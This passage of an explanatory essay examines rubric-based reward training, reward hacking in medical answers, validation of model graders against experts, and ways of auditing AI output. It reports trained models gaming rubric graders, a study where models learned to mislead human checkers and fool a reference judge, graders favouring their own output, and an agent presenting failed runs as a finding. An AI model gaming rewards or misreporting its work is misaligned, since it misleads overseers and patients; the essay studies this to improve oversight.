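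Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These are averages of three training runs, and appropriateness fell in every run. It also fell in an 8-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the two general criteria for the case. One of those criteria was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral.

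Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, so expert authorship alone doesn't make a rubric a safe measure. A developer who looked only at the criteria for each conversation would have reported an improvement.

The team could predict the problem before training. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from paraphrasing an answer. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward. Any developer could run the same check on a new rubric in an afternoon, without experts.

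### How much the judge matters

The size of the loss depends heavily on which model measures it. Appropriateness fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, by 19 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, and by only 8 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training grader. This is a good reason to use a judge from another company, since one related to the grader may share the weaknesses that the trained model has learned to exploit.

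In medicine, judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model. It won 66% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's clear verdicts and 94% of GPT-5.6-luna's. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always chose the trained model, whose answers were more complete, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained one, whose answers were more focused. The value of completeness is partly a matter of taste, and physicians and patients might also disagree about it.

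In writing tasks, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time. This may help explain why Mehta and colleagues, nearly half of whose tasks were business or creative writing, saw no sign of harm. The rubrics may also matter, since experts wrote and tested the ones Mehta and colleagues used, whereas both studies that found harm used rubrics from language models. In HealthBench, whose rubrics came from physicians, 22.5% of the weight goes to errors and unwanted content, compared with under 9% in RubricHub's medical rubrics. Nobody has yet trained a model on physicians' rubrics and checked equally thoroughly for harm.

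### Changing how the marks add up

When a rubric score is a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the crucial advice by mentioning several minor things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a "protocol-level rubric", which sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains.

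The six-line warfarin rubric, which favoured the dangerous answer by 15 points to 9, could be split into two groups. One could contain the lines on the interaction, the signs of bleeding and contacting a professional, worth 9 points together. The other could contain the lines on the enzyme, the blood test and the timing of the pills, worth 10 as a group. The safe answer earns only the first group's points and the dangerous answer only the second's, so grouping cuts the dangerous answer's lead from six points to one. If the second group also has a failure clause for telling the patient that she can safely start tonight, the dangerous answer loses its 10 points and the safe one wins by 9 to 0.

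The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
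| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score after reading the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness and raised coverage further. Most of the improvement came from the grouping. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, about as much as scores varied between training runs. In medicine, asking the grader for one overall score worked just as well, but it doesn't show a developer which criterion an answer failed. In science, only the protocol-level rubric recovered much of the loss.

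The paper concludes that adding up the marks is the main fault, while Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. The last two rows of the table suggest that both explanations are partly right. The extra criterion is whether an answer addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the person who asked. It recovered 29% of the loss alone and 61% together with the protocol-level rubric. However, it covers almost the same things as the test, so some of the gain may come from training the model for that test.

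Other measures helped less. Every run in the table already included a deduction for answers over 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), yet training on the weighted sum still made answers four times as long as before. The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting and deducted points for needless tests, but appropriateness didn't improve. A strong penalty for diverging from the original model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but it also prevented most of the learning, so coverage rose only to 28.4.

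In an experiment that the paper treats as secondary, the team also trained the model to imitate answers from RubricHub, each of which had the highest rubric score of six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model, and coverage was as good as with protocol-level rubrics. Using this kind of rubric to choose among six answers therefore did not cause the harm that came from optimising a model against it for 300 steps. The theory of noisy scores predicts this difference, although the answers may also have been better than anything the small model could write. The training improved answers to open-ended medical questions but lowered the score on a multiple-choice medical exam by 5.7 points.

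### Dropping criteria, reweighting them or stopping early

A model can exploit a criterion most easily if that criterion earns the same reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. They removed the same criteria for all answers to a prompt so that the rewards stayed comparable. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. To grade answers to questions from other sources, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The lead author and several others work for Scale AI.

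With the 8-billion-parameter model and half of the criteria missing, Claude's score late in training averaged 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for standard training, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%. Dropping similarly worded criteria together helped a little more, because otherwise a near-duplicate often remains and keeps rewarding the same trick.

Randomly dropping criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 under standard training. In medicine, the two methods had almost the same peak scores, at 31.5% and 31.2%. Stopping standard training at its peak would have produced a better model than randomly dropping criteria and continuing to train. Random dropping also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

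Finding the best point to stop training normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer compares how likely it was to write them with the rubric and without it. The two probabilities converge as training succeeds, and the developer stops training when they stop converging. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' score. But the signal also reflects the rubric's faults. With the better grader, it kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the model as it was before training.

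Some developers change the criteria's weights during training instead. One method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria that some of a model's current answers meet and others don't. When Yang and colleagues tested it in medicine, the score late in training was 27.0%, lower than with no repair. They suspect POW3R concentrates the reward on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised exams, offers a more principled way to set weights. It models the chance that an answer of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $k$ as

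$$P_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(\theta-b_k)}}$$

where $b_k$ is how hard the criterion is and $a_k$ is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. A developer would then weight each criterion by $a_k$. None of these experiments tried this, so its gain is unknown, but they do give a reason for caution. The theory infers quality from the marks themselves, as whatever makes an answer likely to meet many criteria at once. In these rubrics that is partly length. Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between an answer's length and its score on criteria for content, and almost none for criteria about errors. Weights from item response theory might therefore favour the lines that long answers meet and neglect the line that forbids false statements.

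### Telling a wrong expert from a bad rubric or a bad grader

A high reward for a poor answer can have three causes, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | In the warfarin example | What reveals it | Experiments that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader misread the answer | It accepts "may want to check with a doctor" as clear advice to do so | A better grader marks the same answers with the same rubric | Mahmoud and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
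| The rubric left something out | No line penalises telling her to start tonight | Judges work without the rubric or with criteria kept out of training | Mahmoud and colleagues; *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
| The expert was wrong | A line rewards the advice to take the pills several hours apart | Evidence from outside, or an expert who knows better | None |

A better grader makes the third problem worse, because it applies the false criterion more faithfully. Judges without a rubric might notice the mistake if they know the right answer, but then the developer is relying on a model's knowledge to correct the expert's. The two studies that looked hardest for damage couldn't have found an expert's mistake in their training rubrics, because no expert wrote them. Experts wrote Surge AI's rubrics and a second expert reviewed them, but the new tasks for testing the model came from the same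 process. If both experts believed something false, the model would have earned credit for repeating it. The check by Bansal and colleagues would also miss such a mistake, because it accepts a rubric that matches the experts, whether or not they are right.

Gupta and Joshi describe the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of wrong criteria. Reversing the meaning of the rubrics lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did much less harm. Experts rarely get everything backwards, though. One false criterion about warfarin would hardly change a model's average score, but it could change the advice the model gives to every patient who takes the drug. A developer could measure this by planting false criteria about a few drug interactions in an experimental model's training data, then asking the model about those drugs and similar ones.

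Nearly all the judges that detected these problems are models themselves. On HealthBench's general criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another, with a macro-F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.65. It did worst on criteria about complex answers, where it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57. These figures also come from ordinary answers, not from those of a model trained for hundreds of steps to score well with graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against graders that reason before marking learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger reference judge.

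None of these studies reports asking physicians to compare answers from the trained and untrained medical models. If physicians preferred the untrained model anywhere near as often as the three stronger models did, 100 pairs of answers would be enough to show it. This would cost about $1,400 at ten minutes per pair and Mercor's average rate.

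## What this means for overseeing AI in specialised fields

A hundred comparisons by physicians are affordable, but the work that experts would have to check is getting longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tasks with checkable answers, public models now succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. In GDPval, experts needed more than an hour to compare pieces of work that take about seven hours to produce. If checking generally takes a seventh as long as producing, an expert would need nearly four hours to check a 27-hour legal or medical report, which would cost about $330 at Mercor's average rate.

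Developers leave most of this reading to model graders, which they validate by comparing the graders' judgments with those of experts. This validation is only as reliable as the experts' ability to tell good work from bad.

### Graders that agree with experts

OpenAI trained a model to grade work on GDPval's tasks. The model agreed with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as "only 5% below" the experts, but they still recommend human graders and do not consider the model a full substitute.

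The five points understate the gap. If experts make independent errors and never declare a tie, 71% agreement means that each is right 82% of the time. A grader that is right with probability $q$, and whose errors are unrelated to the experts', then agrees with one of them at the rate

$$0.82q+0.18(1-q)$$

Setting this to 0.66 gives $q=0.75$, so the grader is wrong on 25% of comparisons, and each of its verdicts carries about 60% as much information as an expert's. By the same formula, a perfect grader would agree with a single expert 82% of the time, because the expert is wrong on the other 18%. Agreement can therefore exceed 71%.

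If the errors are related, a high rate of agreement proves even less. In JudgmentBench, the better document was almost always the longer one, so a program that picked the longer document every time would have agreed with an individual attorney about 67% of the time, compared with an estimated 56% between two attorneys. Without using any legal knowledge, the program would have passed a test that required it to agree with attorneys as often as they agree with each other.

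Borgohain and Mariathas report that in MedHELM, a benchmark of medical tasks, a jury of language models reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.47 with clinicians, who reached 0.43 with one another. The jury pools several opinions, while each clinician scores alone. If the ICCs are treated as correlations, one clinician's scores correlate at $\sqrt{0.43}$, or 0.66, with the opinion that clinicians share. The jury's scores correlate with it at 0.47/0.66, or 0.72, and the average of two clinicians' scores would correlate at 0.78. On this estimate, the jury predicts clinicians' shared opinion somewhat better than one clinician does and less well than the average of two, but the figures don't measure whether that opinion is correct.

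The German flashcard study makes a fairer comparison, because it measures physicians and models against the same kind of majority. Philipp and colleagues found a kappa of 0.694 for the best of nine model graders, Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.709 for physicians. That is a strong result for marking short answers against a key, but the graders had two faults that kappa doesn't measure. Four of the five models that graded their own answers marked them more generously than unrelated models did. Seven of the nine also abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, while physicians abstained far more often on hard questions. Developers can treat a physician's abstention as a sign that they need a specialist, but they lose that signal if they use a model that always gives a verdict.

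Model graders do best when the rubric already specifies what answer to look for. In MKA, where each criterion states the expected value, the grader agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, though it still disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as two experts disagreed with each other. Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the grader to avoid favouring Google's own models. They gave it only the finished work and the rubric, whereas the experts could open the original floor plans and X-rays. The grader can therefore apply a correct criterion well but can't tell when the expected value is wrong.

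### When the model knows more than the checker

All these validations rely on the expert being the better judge. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test in which physicians did much worse than the system they might be asked to check. The system, MAI-DxO, diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

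The size of the gap depends on who the physicians were and what they could use. In the 2025 version, they had no search engine, textbooks or colleagues and diagnosed 19.9% of the cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In the new study, physicians without references diagnosed 22%, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, so references alone raised their score by 14 percentage points. The same article relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The study left them out, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining 47-point gap they would close. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients. Microsoft has arranged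 a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Still, suppose the gap is real for the generalists who would use such a system. Microsoft could measure it because every case had a known diagnosis. A physician with a new patient has no known diagnosis to check against. If she replaced the system's diagnosis with her own whenever they differed, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%.

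A physician may be much better at checking a diagnosis than at finding one. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026), in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders. MAI-DxO linked the gums and teeth to the patient's gastric bypass and lack of fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and confirmed it by ordering a vitamin C test. A physician who would never have thought of scurvy can still check the diagnosis by reading that test result.

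Where no such test exists, the value of her review depends on how selective she is. Let $s$ be the chance that she rejects a wrong diagnosis and $f$ the chance that she rejects a right one. If the system is right 83% of the time, most of her rejections are correct only if

$$\frac{s}{f}>\frac{0.83}{0.17}\approx4.9$$

If a system is right 95% of the time, a checker must be more than 19 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one for most of her flags to be correct. If her skill stays the same while the system improves, a growing share of her flags will be false alarms, and the people who use the system may stop listening to her.

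### Faults that benchmarks missed

Experts are better placed to judge work they do every day. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

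The best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this "still a failed task", since a human who had submitted any of this work would have had to revise it. One fault shows what an expert can add. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The result would look clear and well supported to someone who read only the report, so spotting the mistake takes someone who checks the records and knows what a failed run looks like.

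Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none met the standard. Marking by hand also revealed a difference between two models that automatic tests had missed. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which makes them poorly suited to grading.

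These are a few tasks from one organisation, whose staff both set the standard and applied it. Some of the lost marks may reflect house style; another employer might have liked Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, for example. But Epoch's staff do not seem to have been determined to fail the models. They dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

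The results from Microsoft and Epoch are compatible. A diagnosis is one answer to a defined question, and a model that knows more medicine than any physician can be better at finding it. Epoch's models were also strongest on defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They fell short when they had to decide which question was worth asking or whether a result meant anything. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly observes that the newest models' remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. That also makes it hard to write a rubric for them.

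Omissions are a good example. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tells of a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would preserve a tax break worth up to $250,000. It didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, because she must have lived there for two of the five years before selling. Every sentence in the answer could be true, so a layperson who checked them one by one would pass it. A tax adviser notices the gap because she knows that sales slip. (Surge AI sells experts' work, so it has a reason to choose examples like this one.)

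### Critiques, debate and adjudication

A model might point out faults that an expert can't find alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with contractors who review code, using a model they trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than the contractors but also reported some that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

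Debate gives the judge two opposing advisers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they couldn't read. These judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two people who had read the story argue for different answers, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. A later study with AI debaters, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found that debate also helped people judge contested claims about COVID-19 better than a single AI adviser did.

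Both methods work by turning a hard judgment into an easier one. A reviewer can check whether line 40 fails when the list is empty instead of judging whether the whole program is correct, and a debater can settle a dispute about a story by quoting it. In the warfarin example, a critic that writes "spacing out the pills doesn't prevent this interaction; look up CYP2C9" reduces ten minutes of reading to one search. A comment like "the tone could be more reassuring about risk" doesn't make the physician's check any easier, because it gives them nothing to look up.

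The model may also learn to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then asked people with limited time to check the answers. After this training, people approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming tasks. A developer who trains a critic on whether experts find it helpful could get the same result.

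Help can make a reader less careful too. Suppose a physician alone catches 80% of serious errors. With a critic, she catches 95% of those it points out but only 50% of the others, because she has relaxed. (These figures are invented.) If the critic finds a share $c$ of the errors, she catches

$$0.95c+0.5(1-c)$$

and is better off with the critic only if it finds more than two-thirds of them. A developer should therefore measure how many errors the pair catches together, including errors that the critic misses.

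One of MAI-DxO's five roles is a critic that looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, as 字母榜 explains. The same underlying model plays all five roles. The critic may help the system, but the study did not test whether physicians would judge better if they could read its notes.

Adjudication uses another expert instead of a model. Adjudicating every case costs the most, so developers would like to predict which cases experts will disagree on. In HealthBench such predictions were little better than guessing, but Borgohain and Mariathas point to earlier research on eye scans from people with diabetes, in which a model ranked a disputed scan above an undisputed one 78% of the time. For written answers, the practical way to find disputed cases is still to have two people read each answer. The adjudicator then needs something the first two readers lacked, such as both readers' written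 reasons, a reference book or more time, because otherwise her judgment only adds a third vote.

### What can replace opinion

How much all this matters depends on the field, because in some fields reality eventually delivers a verdict that needs no expert.

| Field | What can replace an opinion | Typical wait | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program that checks proofs | Minutes to hours | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
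| Software | Tests | Minutes | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Protein design | A laboratory experiment | Weeks | Whether a protein that works in the laboratory would make a safe drug |
| Diagnosis | A laboratory result, or the course of the illness | Days to years | Which tests to order, and how to read unclear ones |
| Treatment advice | What happens to patients | Months to years | Nearly everything until then |
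| Tax and law | An audit or a court ruling | Years, often never | Nearly everything until then |
| Choice of research questions | Whether the work leads anywhere | Years | Nearly everything, sometimes even afterwards |

Models have improved fastest in the areas covered by the first rows, where developers also depend least on contractors. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Because a computer can check the proof, nobody has to ask several mathematicians whether it is convincing. Mathematicians only need to confirm that the theorem stated at the top is Fermat's.

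Laboratory tests are slow, but their results don't depend on anyone's reputation. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI had 322 proteins made that GPT-6.2 had helped to design, and that 35 attached to their targets. The other 287 failed, however plausible they had looked. Experiments like this can also test experts' judgment. If biochemists had predicted which designs would work, OpenAI could have compared their predictions with the results and learned whose opinion to trust about designs it had no time to make. A data company could test contractors in the same way by slipping closed medical cases and decided lawsuits into their queues, provided neither the contractors nor the model had seen them before.

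Treatment advice is much harder to check in this way, because one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose 1% of patients like the one on warfarin have a serious bleed after good advice and 2% after bad advice (these figures are also invented). A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no ethics committee would approve it. Physicians know about the interaction from pharmacology and past patients, so their opinion on this question summarises older outcomes. It deserves more trust than an opinion about tone, which may not be based on any outcomes.

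Judges and auditors never see most legal and tax advice, and the cases they do see are unusual. A developer that trains a model on legal opinions may not learn for years that its lawyers shared a mistake, so the quality of the panel matters most in these fields.

### An audit of 1,000 answers

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that gives medical advice and asks physicians to read 1,000 of its answers, 50 of which contain a serious error. A physician catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the good answers.

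One reader finds 40 errors, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms, so only 30% of her flags are correct. If the developer withdraws every answer she flagged, 865 answers remain, and about one in 87 still contains a serious error.

A second physician could review the same answers independently, with an answer flagged if either physician flags it. Both would miss an error with probability $0.2\times0.2$, which leaves two of the 50 errors undetected. Both would pass a good answer with probability $0.9\times0.9$, so about 180 of the 950 good answers would be flagged. Compared with using one physician, the developer would catch eight more errors and get 85 more false alarms, which is worthwhile when the errors are dangerous drug advice.

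The calculation depends on independence. If the two readers' misses have a correlation $\rho$, the expected number of errors that both miss is

$$50\,(0.2^2+\rho\times0.2\times0.8)=2+8\rho$$

False alarms can be correlated too, when both physicians distrust the same harmless advice. The table assumes the same correlation for both.

| Correlation between the readers' mistakes | Errors both miss | False alarms | Extra errors found by the second reader |
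|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 180 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 159 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 138 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 95 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the physicians agree more often and raise fewer false alarms, so the audit looks better even though they miss more of the dangerous answers.

The usual way to estimate how many errors two readers have missed fails for the same reason. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. For errors, the estimated total is the first reader's count times the second's, divided by the number that both found. If the readers are independent, the estimate is $40\times40/32$, or 50, which is the true total. With a correlation of 0.5, both readers find 36 of the same errors, and the estimate is 44.4. Together they have found 44, so the developer concludes that the audit is practically complete, even though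 six serious errors remain.

A less skilled second reader can therefore be the better choice if they tend to miss different errors. A pharmacist who catches 70% of the errors, and whose misses are independent of the physician's, would leave three that both readers miss. A second physician who catches 80%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.25 with the first physician's, would leave four. A language model might be a very cheap second reader, but it should preferably be unrelated to the model that wrote the answers, since models tend to grade their own work leniently.

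Someone then has to sort the 228 flagged answers, of which 48 contain real errors. If the developer gives them to a third physician with the same skill and the same ten minutes per answer, she will confirm 38 of the errors and 18 of the false alarms. The resulting list has far fewer false alarms, but it also contains fewer errors than the first reader found alone. If she had each reader's reasons and enough time to catch 95% of the errors, she would confirm 46.

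Each full reading costs about $14,300 at ten minutes per answer. If the readers are independent, the second reading costs roughly $1,800 for each additional error it finds. With a correlation of 0.5 between readers, that rises to $3,600, excluding the cost of checking false alarms.

### Measures for expert panels, and what they cost

A developer can check most of this audit's assumptions. The table gives rough costs based on Mercor's average rate in January, except for the specialist, whose cost is based on $180 an hour, the highest advertised median for medicine.

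| Measure | What it reveals | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeat items | How often experts reverse their own marks | 400 answers, marked again weeks later by the same people | $5,700 |
| Independent second marks | How often two experts disagree | 400 answers, marked by a colleague | $5,700 |
| Planted errors | What share of serious errors experts catch | 100 answers with one error each | $7,200 |
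| Slow checks by a specialist | Mistakes that the panel shares | 50 answers, an hour each | $9,000 |
| Paid reading time | Whether haste was causing errors | Ten minutes per answer instead of five | $7 more per answer |

Hidden repeats work only if the contractor doesn't recognise the item, so they suit large projects with many similar answers. They measure a panel's consistency much better than one person's. If a contractor reverses 17% of her marks, an estimate from 20 repeats could fall anywhere from about zero to a third, so dismissing people on that basis would be close to random.

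Planting errors is the most direct test, because someone already knows what is wrong with the answer. An expert inserts one serious mistake into a good answer, and a second expert confirms that it is serious. The estimate in the table allows 40 minutes for the two experts and ten for the reader. With 100 such answers, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The people who plant the errors should come from outside the panel, because physicians who believe in spacing out the pills would never think to plant that advice as an error. Old guidelines that later evidence overturned are a good source of errors. The developer also has to remove the planted answers before training and keep them rare enough that readers don't start to expect them.

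The specialist's slow check is the only measure in the table designed to find mistakes that the whole panel shares, and it can miss them if she shares them too. It should include answers that the panel approved unanimously, because those are the most likely to contain such mistakes. A closed case or a laboratory result, where available, is better evidence than her opinion.

Giving experts more time per label may not raise the total cost. Doubling the time from five minutes to ten doubles the price of a label, but this pays off if an expert who is right 70% of the time at five minutes is right at least 78% of the time at ten. The developer can test both time limits on the planted errors and compare how often the experts are right.

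Publishing the agreement rate takes the least extra work of any measure, since the second marks already exist. To be useful, the figure has to come with the pass rate, the number of experts per answer, the name of the statistic, whether it compares two experts or one expert with a majority, and whether the experts discussed the answers before marking them. The main drawback is that a data company that publishes a kappa of 0.4 will lose business to a rival that publishes nothing, unless customers start asking every company for the figure.
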